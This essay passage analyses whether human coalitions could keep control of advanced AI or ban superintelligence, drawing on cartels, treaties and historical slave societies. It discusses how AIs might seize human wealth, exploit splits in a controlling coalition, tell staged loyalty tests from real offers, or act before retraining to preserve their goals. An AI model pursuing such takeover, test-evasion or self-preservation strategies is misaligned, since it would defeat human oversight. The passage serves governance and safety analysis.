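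*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a similar objection. AIs could respect one another's property while taking ours, just as a man can take eggs from his hens without being a thief. They might be able to inspect one another's minds to check that none planned to rob the others, or jointly build a new AI to represent them all. Humans probably couldn't take part in such deals, because they couldn't tell a trustworthy design from one that would cheat them. The page compares human ownership of most of the world to a city where mice legally own most of the property and make the big decisions. In such a city, the human residents would end up with almost all the power, whatever the law said.

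Assadi doubts that AIs could check one another so reliably, since neural networks are opaque even to themselves. If he is right, AIs would have to judge one another partly by past behaviour, as people do, including whether they had robbed humans. But robbing humans might matter as little to AIs making that judgement as taking eggs from hens does among people.

The strength of Assadi's argument also depends on how much people own. Suppose humans own a share *h* of all wealth, and AIs could seize it and divide it among themselves in proportion to what they already have. Each AI's wealth would grow by a factor of 1/(1 − *h*). If the precedent gave each AI a probability *x* of later losing everything, seizure would increase its expected wealth whenever *x* was smaller than *h*. If humans owned 5 percent, AIs would have enough reason not to seize it if they believed their risk of losing everything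 was slightly above 5 percent. If humans owned 90 percent, AIs would have to believe the risk was above 90 percent.

This ignores the losses AIs would suffer in a fight, which would help protect humans. It also ignores heavy taxes, which might frighten other owners less than outright seizure. Still, it suggests that fear of a precedent would protect a small class of human owners much better than it would protect humans if they owned nearly everything, as they probably will when AIs first become strong enough to rob them.

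Assadi accepts that his argument depends on AIs joining the economy gradually. He gives a 5 to 10 percent chance of a software intelligence explosion, in which AIs rapidly improve AI without more chips. If Greenblatt is right that AIs will go from automating AI research to outperforming everyone at their jobs in about a year, AIs might have little time to acquire savings and trading partners before they stop needing people.

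The proposal might slow that transition, because a company would have less reason to spend billions training an AI that could keep its wages. On AXRP, Assadi says one could see property rights as a conditional pause, which takes effect only if alignment is hard, because an aligned AI would willingly give its wages to its creator. But companies could avoid the pause by moving to a country where they still owned their AIs, so the pause would work only if the main AI powers adopted similar laws.

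### Not building superintelligence

With a direct ban on superintelligence, there would be none to control or bargain with. Members of the US Congress have introduced a bill for such a ban. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) defends an international agreement, probably led by the United States and China, to halt the advance of AI capabilities until people know how to build superintelligence safely, which could take decades.

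MIRI compares the agreement to a wartime alliance. Churchill remained a fervent anti-communist when he backed the Soviet Union against Germany, and China's Nationalists and Communists suspended their civil war to fight Japan. Similarly, the United States and China wouldn't have to trust each other much if both feared superintelligence more than they feared each other. In one scenario MIRI finds plausible, one of them is fairly confident that building superintelligence would kill everyone, and the other is unsure enough to hesitate. Other states and companies might still want to race, so the coalition would have to make it impossible for them to succeed.

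MIRI acknowledges that coalitions last only as long as the threat that brings them together, and the longest of its seven historical examples lasted ten years. A halt might have to last several times as long. A successful halt would also prevent the events that could convince doubters of the danger, whereas people in wartime London could see the threat from Germany for themselves. The drawbacks of halting, however, would be easy to see. Barnett expects the argument for supporting technology in general but not AI to become less credible as AI accounts for more of economic growth.

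A permanent ban would need a coalition that lasts as long as the one needed for permanent control. A temporary ban would need less. A coalition with a 1 percent risk of breaking each year has about a 74 percent chance of lasting 30 years, twice its chance of lasting a century. But nobody can know in advance that 30 years will be enough. Greenblatt hopes to solve alignment with the help of extremely powerful AIs, while researchers under a halt would have only weaker ones. Redwood Research mentions a pause of several decades as an acceptable outcome, but thinks it would probably be harder to achieve than deferring to AIs. After the halt, people would still have to decide who should control superintelligence, or whether anyone should.

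The best reason to think a ban on superintelligence would be easier to maintain than permanent control is that members could detect many breaches before the breaches did much harm. Once superintelligence exists, a member can loosen control by copying a file or giving a private order. Under a ban, a member that cheated would first have to acquire many chips, power them and keep them hidden. If inspectors found the site, the other members would still have time to respond, because the cheating member wouldn't yet have a superintelligence to defend it. The coalition also wouldn't have to resist persuasion by an AI far cleverer than its members.

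MIRI proposes monitoring the production, distribution and use of computing power for AI. It also proposes banning research that advances AI capabilities, so that anyone cheating would have to hide the research as well as the final training run. If a state had a 30 percent chance of hiding each, and the two were independent, it would have a 9 percent chance of hiding both. They probably wouldn't be independent, since a state good at hiding laboratories would probably be good at hiding data centres too.

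Secret research would be harder to detect than a giant data centre, because a small team can test some ideas on a modest number of chips. It could also make the data centre easier to hide by reducing the number of chips needed. If research halved that number every two years, a project that would take 100,000 chips today would take about 3,000 in ten years. A ban that covered only large training runs would therefore get weaker over time, even if inspectors detected every large run.

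A ban would also increase the reward for cheating, since a successful cheat would have the world's only superintelligence. If the payoffs were like those in the AI enforcer example, the coalition would have to stop about 96 percent of attempts to be sure of deterring cheating. A state that expected superintelligence to kill its own people wouldn't need to be deterred. Similarly, in Fudenberg and Koh's model, neither firm wants to race if the danger is high enough.

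Much therefore depends on whether the members keep agreeing about the danger, and progress in alignment could make consensus harder. Suppose 15 years into the halt, researchers announce a promising method that nobody can test on a real superintelligence. One government might conclude that the danger has passed, while another still thinks the method would kill everyone. The first would want to end the halt and the second to enforce it, and each could sincerely claim to be following the agreement.

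## How long human coalitions have lasted

A ban on superintelligence might need rival governments to cooperate for 30 years, and permanent control would need far longer. The argument from disunity is that they won't cooperate for that long. Nobody can measure the yearly risk that a coalition controlling advanced AI will break up, because no such coalition has a long enough record. But researchers have recorded how long other coalitions lasted and what ended them.

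### Cartels and the temptation to cheat

Companies in a price-fixing cartel secretly agree to keep prices high. Each can gain by undercutting the others, who can't sue because the agreement is illegal. States that agreed to restrain AI would be in a similar position.

In *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2010), Levenstein and Suslow studied 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990. The cartels lasted 8.1 years on average, with a median of 7. Together they colluded for 654 years, so their average risk of breaking up was 81/654, or about 12.4 percent, per year. A coalition that faced that risk each year would have a 27 percent chance of lasting ten years.

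This figure is probably too pessimistic for AI. Almost 80 percent of the cartels ended when antitrust authorities intervened, whereas a coalition controlling AI would have at least some governments on its side. Levenstein and Suslow attribute only six endings mainly to cheating, a rate of about 0.9 percent a year. The true rate of defection must be between these two figures, because some members defected by going to the authorities.

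In 1993 the US Department of Justice began encouraging cartel members to confess by guaranteeing amnesty to the first one that did so before an investigation started. Applications rose from about one a year to about two a month. Companies chose carefully what to confess. Rhône-Poulenc, a chemical company already in trouble over a vitamins cartel, told the authorities about another in methionine, which had stopped having much effect on prices because Monsanto refused to join. It kept quiet about a third cartel, in methylglucamine, whose two members controlled the entire world market.

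An AI that wanted more freedom could make an offer much like the Department of Justice's amnesty offer to cartels, with a large reward for the first faction to help it and nothing for the rest. A long record of cooperation might not be much protection, since the cartels that ended with an amnesty application had lasted 10.3 years on average, longer than most cartels.

About a third of the cartels compensated members when sales didn't match the agreed shares, and those cartels were significantly less likely to break up. Cartels that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to break up, though perhaps only troubled cartels needed to retaliate. Members close to bankruptcy were too impatient to keep colluding, as the model of repeated restraint predicts. These findings suggest that a coalition controlling AI should compensate members for what they lose through restraint.

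Paying members to stay in a coalition doesn't stop outsiders from competing with it. The vitamin B6 cartel ended mainly because of exports from China, whose share of the world market rose from 3 percent in 1991 to 48 percent in 1993. A coalition of today's leading AI companies could likewise lose control to outsiders, even if every member stayed loyal.

### Constitutions and the cost of flexibility

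A constitution has to restrain the people best placed to break it. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007), in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, recorded 792 constitutions in independent states between 1789 and 2006. Governments had replaced 518 of them and formally suspended another 82, leaving 192 in force. From these records, they estimate that half of constitutions are dead by age 18 and that 19 percent are left at 50. (Their later book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, puts the halfway point at 19 years.)

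This is a yearly risk of about 3.8 percent up to age 18 and 3.0 percent from 18 to 50. Constitutions are therefore much more durable than cartels, but even at the lower rate, a coalition would have only about a 5 percent chance of lasting a century.

People don't seem to be getting better at making constitutions last. The average lifespan was 21 years up to the First World War and has been 12 since. Elkins and colleagues still find a trend towards shorter lifespans after allowing for wars, coups and differences in how the documents were written.

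Constitutions that are easy to change last much longer. Elkins and colleagues estimate that an easily amended constitution has a 70 percent chance of lasting 50 years, compared with 13 percent for one that is hard to amend. The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014) reports that only 14 of the 900 national constitutions ever enacted had lasted at least 100 years. Norway's had lasted 200, which Ginsburg and Melton attributed mainly to its flexibility.

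It would be a mistake to conclude that a coalition controlling AI should simply make its rules easy to amend.

 

Presidents in Brazil, Argentina and Colombia got amendments passed that lifted their own term limits, so the constitutions stayed in force without that restraint on the president. Similarly, an agreement limiting how much AIs may do unsupervised might last for centuries while its members raised the limit every year, if they could easily amend it.

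A country can also replace its constitution without changing much else. The Dominican Republic has adopted 29 since 1844, the most of any country, and Elkins and colleagues find that its pattern of rule stayed authoritarian throughout. So how often countries replace their constitutions is only a rough guide to how often the coalitions behind them break up.

### Alliances and common enemies

In *Premature Alliance Termination* (2006), Leeds and Savun examined 304 alliances between pairs of states, formed between 1816 and 1989. Those that ended lasted 9.3 years on average, but many ended without a betrayal. Of the 304 alliances, members violated 105 and renegotiated 75. Another 47 expired on schedule, and 33 ended because a member lost its independence. The remaining 44 were still in force or had given way to new alliances with the same main obligations.

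Alliances were more likely to end early if, since signing, a member's power or political system had changed, the outside threat had changed, or a member had found another ally. Leeds and Savun counted a change of more than 10 percent in a state's share of world power as significant. If AI makes some economies and armies grow much faster than others, members of a controlling coalition could undergo changes that large within a few years of signing.

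The Allied coalition of 1941–45 depended heavily on a shared threat. In January 1942 the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and 23 other states promised not to make a separate peace. Doing so might have spared any of them much fighting, but the others would have noticed at once, and it would have strengthened Germany. The three main allies kept the promise. They did cheat in ways that were harder to detect. Soviet spies, for example, copied secrets from the American atomic bomb project while the two countries were allies. Germany and Japan surrendered in 1945, and by June 1948 the Soviet Union was blockading West Berlin while its former allies flew in food.

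The danger that united a coalition against AI might last as long as the technology, because AI wouldn't surrender, but people might stop believing in the danger sooner.

An alliance can also last for decades without anyone learning whether its members would fight. *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003) finds that when war came between 1816 and 1944, members kept about 75 percent of their commitments. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann (2018) extend the period to 2003 in *Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war* and find a rate of 50 percent. Chiba, Johnson and Leeds (2025) use updated data and several definitions of reliability in *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* and estimate that members fulfilled about two-thirds of the alliances that war tested.

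Suppose a coalition controlling AI faced a comparable test every ten years, such as having to shut down AIs that its members' economies relied on. If it had a one-in-three chance of failing each test, its risk of breaking up in a given year would be about 4 percent, close to that of a young constitution.

That may be too harsh, because the most successful alliances are never tested in war. Storm (2023) points out in *Measuring alliance reliability* that counts based on wars leave out alliances that deterred an attack. By one such count, the United States has not fulfilled a single alliance commitment since 1945, although most of its alliances have endured.

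### Leaving a treaty openly

States seldom withdraw from treaties. In *Exiting Treaties* (2005), Helfer counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, compared with 32,021 ratifications. Of the 5,416 treaties concluded in that period, 191 (3.5 percent) had at least one withdrawal. The share was higher for older treaties, at 14 percent for those from the first five years after the Second World War.

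Schmidt's *Damaged Relations* counts even fewer withdrawals, 572 unilateral ones compared with 74,255 ratifications between 1945 and 2010. Different definitions probably explain some of the difference. Schmidt excludes coordinated withdrawals, while Helfer's total includes routine ones, such as leaving an old convention when joining its replacement.

These figures are encouraging, but many treaties require little that members wouldn't do anyway. A state that leaves seems to face modest consequences. Schmidt estimates that the other members ratify 7.9 percent fewer agreements with it over the next seven years, and that the effect is larger when the withdrawal harms them or attracts a lot of attention.

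States that leave international organisations sometimes return. Indonesia left the United Nations in 1965, and the Soviet Union and eight of its allies left the World Health Organization early in the Cold War. All of them returned within a few years, and the organisations treated their absence as a pause in participation. This is some evidence against the premise that lost control is hard to regain, although none of these states had done anything irreversible while they were out.

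Counts of withdrawals also miss members that stay and cheat.

### Restraints that failed

The Soviet Union cheated on the Biological Weapons Convention for most of the treaty's first two decades. The convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling germ weapons, but it has no inspectors. Around the time it took effect, the Soviet Union set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that became part of a secret weapons programme employing tens of thousands of people. The programme could give the country a weapon that its rivals had abandoned.

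Outsiders had reason to suspect that the Soviet Union was breaking the Biological Weapons Convention. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the weapons programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. The convention remains in force but still has no system of inspections. The case suggests that a ban on AI research would be hard to enforce, because that research could also take place in laboratories that do legitimate work.

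Cheating on the interwar naval treaties was much easier to see. In 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their battleship fleets, with Japan allowed three tons for every five that Britain and the United States each had. Battleships take years to build in large shipyards, so no country could have built many in secret, though Japan did understate the size of some of its cruisers. But Japan wanted equality and could leave the treaties openly, so better inspections wouldn't have kept it in. It gave notice in 1934 and was free of the limits at the end of 1936.

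The Baruch Plan never produced a coalition. In 1946 the United States, the only country with atomic bombs, proposed that an international authority take control of all dangerous nuclear work. The reward for cheating would have been enormous, since a state with hidden bombs might have been the only nuclear power. The plan therefore gave the authority inspectors and control of uranium supplies, and allowed no state to veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto. It tested its own bomb in 1949. Countries negotiating an AI-enforced treaty would have to resolve the same disagreement over who disarms first.

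The two countries later agreed to limit their nuclear arsenals, helped by satellites that let them count each other's missile silos. Most of those agreements have since ended. The United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019, after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile, and the Open Skies Treaty in 2020. That left New START, a 2010 treaty that capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Each side could already destroy the other, so a few extra warheads would have gained it little. Inspectors could visit bases to check compliance, but inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and didn't resume. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during its war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor.

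### Restraints that have lasted

The Antarctic Treaty took effect in 1961 and still holds in 2026. It bans military bases and weapons tests, and it sets aside the territorial claims of seven countries without settling them. A later protocol bans mining. Members can inspect one another's stations at any time. They have had few reasons to cheat, because a secret base would be expensive to supply and of little military use.

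Every member of the United Nations has joined the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, although a company could make some money by cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that air samples taken far from any factory showed emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising for several years. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, where the authorities cracked down and emissions fell. It also helped that companies had developed substitutes, rich countries helped poorer ones pay for the change, and members restricted trade with countries that stayed out.

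The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, is a harder test because a state can gain a great deal from having a bomb. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. As of 2026, nine do. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty. North Korea joined, cheated, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

Inspectors have caught some cheating, but they missed Iraq's secret programme before the 1991 Gulf War and gained wider powers afterwards. Fear of discovery is only one reason most members have kept to the treaty. Many have nuclear-armed allies to protect them. A bomb is also difficult to make, and a state that tries may face sanctions or attack. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and Iran then suspended cooperation with the inspectors.

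Whether the treaty is a hopeful precedent depends on how many defectors a coalition controlling AI could survive. One more nuclear state made the world more dangerous, but most other members still had good reasons to stay in the treaty. If a single uncontrolled superintelligence could overpower everyone, a similar record would be a failure.

Coalitions seem to last longer when cheating is easy to see, but that can't be enough, since Japan left the naval treaties openly. The Antarctic Treaty and the Montreal Protocol also had the advantage that countries could gain fairly little by defecting. In this respect AI looks much more like nuclear weapons, and perhaps worse, because AI can also run factories and do research.

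### How far the record applies to AI

Some of the agreements that have lasted may still break. A treaty with a 1 percent annual risk of breaking has about a 52 percent chance of lasting 65 years, as the Antarctic Treaty has, so we can't tell from its survival so far whether its risk is 1 percent or almost zero. The 9.3-year average for alliances, on the other hand, probably understates how long they last, because it leaves out the 44 that hadn't ended or that continued under a new treaty.

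Secret coalitions are even harder to count. According to *Cartel Detection and Duration Worldwide*, most published estimates are that authorities uncover 10 to 33 percent of cartels. Some undetected cartels may have lasted for decades because their members were discreet and loyal, while others may have collapsed before anyone noticed them. Levenstein and Suslow think their own sample misses many of these short-lived cartels. Their earlier survey of cartel studies, *What Determines Cartel Success?* (2006), found that cartels lasted about five years on average and that many broke up in less than one.

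A constitution's risk of ending peaks at about 15 years and then falls steadily until 50, according to *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (2009), a blog post based on the later book by Elkins and colleagues. The risk for cartels doesn't seem to fall in the same way. Only a third of those that lasted five years lasted ten, which is an annual risk of about 20 percent, though the antitrust crackdown of the 1990s may have caught many at that age.

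Even where the average risk of ending falls over time, individual coalitions may not be getting safer. Suppose half of all coalitions have a 10 percent annual risk, half have a 1 percent risk, and these risks never change. The average risk starts at 5.5 percent, but after 30 years most of the fragile coalitions have ended and the average among the survivors is about 1.5 percent. Someone founding a coalition to control AI wouldn't benefit from this kind of decline, because they wouldn't know which sort they had founded.

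None of these coalitions had advanced AI to monitor its members. AI inspectors might have noticed Biopreparat's purchases or spotted CFC-11 factories sooner, and they could make secret cheating rarer. They would have done less to preserve the naval treaties or New START, which ended when governments openly stopped wanting them.

These coalitions also differed from a coalition controlling AI in what they were trying to restrain. A capable AI might look for the general most likely to defect and offer him a country to run, which a warhead can't do. Coalitions that ruled over other people, such as slaveholders, are better precedents for that danger because their subjects could bargain, escape or take sides when their rulers fought each other.

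## What divided rulers did with the people they controlled

Slaveholders, sultans and conquerors ruled people who could plan, bargain and fight, and who had good reason to take advantage when their rulers quarreled. Those people had a right to be free, which AIs may or may not share, so the comparison covers only how rulers keep or lose control. Quarrels among the rulers sometimes ended their rule within a few years, but in many other cases such quarrels made almost no difference.

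### Saint-Domingue: rivals bid for fighters

In 1789 Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, was the most valuable European colony. Popkin (2014), in *The Haitian Revolution (1791-1804)*, puts its population at 30,000 whites, 28,000 free people of colour and 480,000 slaves. The free people of colour owned about a third of the slaves and made up most of the militia that controlled them. The arrangement seemed to work. Geggus (1978), in *The British Occupation of Saint Domingue 1793-98*, notes the paradox that the world's only successful slave revolt happened in a colony where slaves had previously resisted rather little.

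The free population split first. Free people of colour offered to side with the whites against the slaves in return for political rights, but most whites refused, fearing that any concession would undermine slavery. In August 1791 slaves in the north rose in a coordinated revolt and burned the plantations, while free people of colour rebelled separately in the west. The leaders of the slave revolt asked only for freedom for themselves and their families, and for three days a week when the other slaves could work for themselves, but the whites refused this too.

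At this point the rulers could still unite, and for a while they did. Macmillan's *The Outbreak of Revolt* explains that in April 1792 France gave free people of colour full citizenship, hoping to win their help against the revolt. By the autumn, French troops had regained most of the colony.

Two new quarrels then undid this. News that revolutionaries in Paris had overthrown the king divided the white colonists, most of whom refused to obey Sonthonax and Polverel, the commissioners revolutionary France had sent to take charge of the colony. In early 1793 France also went to war with Britain and Spain. Johnson's *Becoming Spanish in Florida* describes how Spain, which held the eastern part of the island, offered the rebel leaders freedom for their families and posts in its army. Thousands of former slaves went on to fight for Spain, and by 1794 they held nearly half of Saint-Domingue, according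 to Age of Revolutions' *Lesec from Brave Mulato into Blackness* (2018).

Emancipation began as a tactic in a fight between French officials. On 20 June 1793 the colony's new governor, Galbaud, led a force of sailors against the commissioners in the main city, Cap Français. The commissioners were outnumbered, so they offered freedom to any enslaved man in the city who would fight for them. They won, but some 3,000 people died, according to Island Luminous. The commissioners could hardly send their new soldiers back to the plantations, and Spain was still recruiting, so between August and October they freed every slave in the colony. In the August decree, which appears in Macmillan's *Liberty for All?*, Sonthonax asked the men in Spanish service, "Do the Spanish free their own slaves?"

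Spain did not abolish slavery, which limited what it could offer. In May 1794, after the government in Paris had abolished slavery in all French colonies, Toussaint Louverture left the Spanish and brought the best-organised force on the island over to France. Meanwhile, planters had called in British troops to preserve slavery. Britain sent more than 20,000 soldiers over the decade, according to Geggus's *The British Army and the Slave Revolt*, and withdrew in 1798 after secret negotiations with Toussaint.

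Peace between Britain and France in 1801 let Napoleon send armies across the Atlantic, which gave the old rulers another chance. In Guadeloupe, the French restored slavery by force in 1802. In Saint-Domingue, they captured Toussaint, and most of his generals submitted. But the generals took up arms again once it was clear that the French meant to bring back slavery. Yellow fever killed much of the French army, and a new war with Britain cut off its reinforcements. Haiti declared independence on 1 January 1804.

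So rulers who had lost control for eight years regained it in one colony but not in the other, where the former slaves had acquired a large, experienced army. They never lost control in Martinique, where slavery survived under British occupation, as Mississippi Free Press' *The First Abolition Was in Revolutionary France* notes. Whether the war freed the people enslaved on an island therefore depended on which empire won there.

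Popkin thinks superior weapons let the whites control Saint-Domingue until the French Revolution divided them and turned the free people of colour against them. BnF's *Slave uprisings in french colonies* attributes emancipation to the military crisis, the abolitionist past of one of the commissioners, and a massive revolt that nobody had defeated. The strength of the revolt seems essential, because slaves in western Martinique also rebelled during a civil war between white colonists, in 1790, and remained slaves. A quarrel among the rulers gave each side a reason to look for allies, but the slaves of Saint-Domingue got freedom in return because they already had an army in the field.

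### Egypt: a succession goes wrong

Sultan al-Salih Ayyub of Egypt built an army of slaves without having to offer them anything. He belonged to the Ayyubid family, whose members ruled Egypt and Syria and often fought each other, and a cousin had once imprisoned him. He wanted soldiers with no ties to his relatives, so he bought large numbers of Turkic boys and had them trained as cavalry. Such soldiers, called mamluks, usually gained their legal freedom after training but were expected to stay loyal to the man who had bought them. In his chapter of *Arming Slaves* (2006), Reuven Amitai explains that Muslim rulers valued them because they came from far away and had no part in local disputes over politics, doctrine or kinship.

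In 1249 King Louis IX of France invaded Egypt, and al-Salih died during the war. His widow, Shajar al-Durr, and a few senior officials hid his death until his son Turanshah arrived from his post in Mesopotamia. The mamluks did much to defeat the invasion, and the Egyptians captured Louis. Turanshah then began giving his own followers the best positions and threatening his father's men. On 2 May 1250 a group of mamluks killed him.

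The killers made Shajar al-Durr ruler, then replaced her with a mamluk officer called Aybak, and then gave Aybak an Ayyubid child as nominal co-ruler to keep up the appearance of Ayyubid rule. The Ayyubid ruler of Syria invaded in 1251 to recover Egypt, but some of his own mamluks deserted to Aybak during the battle.

The mamluks were also divided. In 1254 Aybak had his main rival murdered, and many of the rival's comrades fled to Syria and offered their services to Ayyubid princes. The old ruling family could now use its former servants against each other, and one prince tried twice to invade Egypt with the exiles' help. Both attempts failed, and mamluk sultans ruled Egypt until the Ottomans conquered it in 1517.

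The Ayyubids' disunity mattered mostly before the coup, because it led al-Salih to give so much military power to outsiders. A chief executive who didn't trust his colleagues might hand his company's work to AIs for similar reasons. Al-Salih's training of his mamluks seems to have worked quite well. They fought for him, but their loyalty didn't pass to his heir, who was about to take away what they had.

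### Mexico: neighbours back a stranger

Hernán Cortés resembles an AI that has already escaped, or one that a foreign power has built, because the Aztecs never controlled him. They did control the cities that paid them tribute, and some of these cities were glad to help Cortés when he landed in 1519 with about 500 men. Tlaxcala, an independent state that the Aztecs had fought for decades and cut off from salt, attacked the Spaniards at first and then became their most important ally.

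Cortés entered the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, as a guest and took its ruler, Moctezuma, hostage. In 1520 the city's people drove the Spaniards out with heavy losses, and the survivors retreated to Tlaxcala. The Aztecs then offered Tlaxcala peace and an alliance against the Spaniards. One of Tlaxcala's commanders, Xicotencatl the Younger, was in favour, but its other leaders refused. They knew from experience not to trust the Aztecs, and the few hundred remaining Spaniards seemed less of a threat.

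The empire's core also split. Tenochtitlan ruled in alliance with two other cities, and in one of them, Texcoco, a prince named Ixtlilxochitl had been fighting his brothers over the throne for years. He joined Cortés, who used Texcoco as the base for his attack. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) puts the final assault force at about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors. Tenochtitlan fell in August 1521. The Tlaxcalans received some privileges for their help but still became subjects of the Spanish crown.

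Kokotajlo is astonished that the Spaniards were divided too. The governor of Cuba sent a force about twice the size of Cortés's to arrest him, and Cortés had to defeat it in the middle of the conquest. Kokotajlo asks why no local ruler played the Spaniards off against each other. He answers that the Spaniards were more cunning and were "presumably" united in the ways that mattered, which comes close to restating the puzzle. It probably also mattered that a Spaniard who deserted Cortés had little to gain except by joining another Spaniard. Moctezuma did exchange messages with the force from Cuba, but most of its men ended up fighting for Cortés, who could promise them gold.

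Kokotajlo concludes that a takeover by AI might look more like a war between two groups of humans, one of which has AI advisers, than a war between humans and robots. The group with the advisers wins, and by the end the advisers are in charge. Some readers objected that smallpox, which killed many people in Mexico during the war, mattered more than he had allowed. He added a caveat that such conquests might require a period of chaos, then withdrew it after reading three long histories. He also points to the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized ports around the Indian Ocean without the help of a plague. Kokotajlo says that he isn't a historian, and three conquests from one period aren't enough to show how often small forces fail. But whatever role disease played, most of the people who brought down Tenochtitlan were its neighbours, which is the part of the story relevant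 to disunity.

### Who frees an enemy's slaves

In November 1775, Lord Dunmore, the British governor of Virginia, offered freedom to rebels' slaves who would bear arms for the king. Perhaps a thousand reached him, and smallpox killed many of them. The offer didn't extend to slaves of loyal owners, and Dunmore kept his own slaves. Other British commanders made broader offers later, and when the war ended in 1783, about 3,000 black people left New York as free men and women on British ships. Slavery survived the war in the United States, which had about 700,000 slaves in 1790 and nearly four million in 1860.

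The American Civil War ended differently, with the abolition of slavery. In May 1861 three enslaved men who had been building Confederate defences escaped to a Union fort in Virginia. Its commander refused to return them, arguing that they were enemy property useful in war. Many thousands followed, and the government in Washington had to decide what to do with them. President Lincoln's proclamation of January 1863 declared the slaves in rebel territory free and opened the army to black men. About 180,000 served, many of them former slaves. But the proclamation left slavery alone in the slave states that had stayed loyal, and Kentucky and Delaware kept it until a constitutional amendment ended it in December 1865.

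By March 1865 even the Confederacy, which had gone to war to protect slavery, was so short of soldiers that it passed a law to enlist slaves. The war ended weeks later, before the law had much effect.

*Arming Slaves* finds that states at war were usually cautious about freeing an enemy's slaves, because doing so could disrupt slavery at home. Dunmore and Lincoln tried to avoid that disruption by freeing only the enemy's slaves. France went further in Saint-Domingue when it was about to lose the colony. Popkin notes that nobody applied the French abolition decree in the Indian Ocean colonies, which Britain was not threatening. So rulers were most willing to free slaves when they owned few themselves or were losing badly.

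If this carries over to AI, ordinary competition may be less dangerous to human control than the argument from disunity suggests. Two profitable companies with obedient AIs would both lose something if AIs in general became harder to control. A coalition member that has fallen hopelessly behind or is about to lose a war is more worrying. It might release a model, or accept an AI's help on the AI's terms, because it doesn't expect to benefit much from future control. A movement that thought AIs ought to be free might do the same without being desperate.

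### Quarrels that changed little

Sparta conquered Messenia, in the south-west of Greece, by about 600 BC and forced its people to farm as helots, who were bound to the land and owed much of the harvest to Spartan masters. The helots greatly outnumbered the Spartans. They revolted on a large scale after an earthquake in the 460s, and some of the rebels held a mountain for years until Sparta let them leave the country, but most of the helots stayed under control.

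Spartans quarreled among themselves. In the 470s they accused Pausanias, a commander from one of their royal families, of promising helots freedom and citizenship if they helped him take power. He starved to death after taking refuge in a temple, and Sparta kept control of the helots.

Outside rivals were a greater danger, though even they sometimes helped Sparta control the helots. During its long war with Sparta, Athens built a fort in Messenia and encouraged helots to desert to it. But when the two cities allied in 421 BC, Athens promised to help if Sparta's slaves revolted. The city of Thebes defeated Sparta in 371 BC and invaded its territory the following winter, and the Theban general Epaminondas set up Messenia as an independent state. While the invaders were nearby, Sparta offered freedom to helots who would defend it, and more than 6,000 reportedly volunteered. Sparta kept the helots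 of its home region, Laconia, for well over another century.

Sparta also armed helots in more normal times. It sent them on long, distant campaigns, which left more Spartan citizens at home to put down a revolt, according to Peter Hunt's chapter in *Arming Slaves*. Hunt suggests that arming helots made them less likely to rebel. The book finds no link in American history between arming slaves and slave revolts, since soldiers often gained privileges they would lose in a revolution. In Portuguese southern Africa, plantation owners used a group of military slaves, the Chikunda, to control the slaves and tenants who worked the land. An AI developer that pays or trusts some AIs to watch others hopes for something similar.

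The European empires fought over the Caribbean throughout the 18th century, but their wars did little to weaken slavery. Generals who captured a sugar island usually wanted it to keep producing sugar. Britain captured Guadeloupe, Martinique and Havana during the Seven Years' War and returned all of them in 1763 with slavery intact.

Slaveholders in the United States disagreed about tariffs, banks and which party should govern, but they mostly stood together on slavery for 70 years. History Today's *Anti-Slavery and the French Revolution* explains that the constitution counted each slave as three-fifths of a person in allotting seats in the House of Representatives, which gave slaveholding states extra votes to defend slavery. After Haiti became independent, governments that had recently been at war with each other all avoided close ties with it. The United States didn't recognise it until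 1862. France did so in 1825, but demanded a heavy indemnity for the former slaveholders.

Most slaves who rebelled lost. BnF counts more than 100 armed slave revolts in the Americas, and a similar number of conspiracies that never became revolts. Most revolts involved a few dozen people. Only about 15 involved 1,000 or more, and nearly half of those took place in Saint-Domingue between 1791 and 1793. Slaveholders often divided slaves more effectively than slaves divided them. Many conspiracies failed because somebody informed on the plotters, sometimes in return for freedom.

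Saint-Domingue and Mexico are therefore poor guides to how often a quarrel among rulers frees the people under them. They are famous partly because the outcome was so unusual. But permanent control has to survive every quarrel, including the rare ones that happen when the rulers also face a capable opponent. Slavery in the Caribbean survived several wars between the empires before the one that ended it in Saint-Domingue.

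### What differs with AI

A planter who suspected that his foreman might go over to the Spanish had no good way to find out, but AI developers can copy an AI and test it. Suppose an AI would accept one in every 1,000 offers to betray its owner. If the developer stages 10,000 such offers, the chance that the AI refuses them all is about 1 in 22,000. But this works only if the AI can't tell staged offers from real ones, because otherwise it could refuse every staged offer and still accept the first real one.

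Developers can also retrain an AI, and a similar power over their soldiers might have saved the Ayyubids. Turanshah inherited mamluks who had become loyal to his father over years. A new chief executive could have the company's AIs trained to obey her before she took over. But the mamluks killed Turanshah largely because they expected to lose their positions under him. An AI that wanted to keep its current goals would have a similar reason to act before it was retrained, and the months of a leadership change would give it a good opportunity.

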